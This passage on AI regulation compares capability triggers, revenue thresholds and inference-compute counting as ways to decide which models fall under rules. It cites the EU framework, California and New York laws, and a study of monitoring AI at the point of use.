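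Capability triggers are based on what a model can do, rather than using training compute as a proxy. The European Commission can already classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, could qualify. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the final version dropped that wording. Capability triggers act late because the best evidence arrives only after training, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Developers also can't be sure in advance whether the rules will apply. These triggers work better as an addition to compute thresholds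 than as a replacement for them.

Revenue is easy to check from company accounts and doesn't depend on how a company divides compute between training and use. Rules for whole companies can also cover decisions that tests of individual models would miss, such as offering much longer reasoning on an existing model. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can turn into box-ticking, that licensing could favour established companies, and that responsibility is hard to assign when many people develop an open model. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would also fall below a revenue threshold. California and New York use revenue only as an additional condition. A company with billions in revenue falls outside both laws if none of its models passes 10^26 operations, so the revenue test exempts small companies but doesn't cover models that the compute test misses.

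Regulators could instead count inference compute directly, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends for any measure of performance. But a developer can't know before release how much compute users will use, and tracking it afterwards raises privacy problems. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI at the point of use. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.
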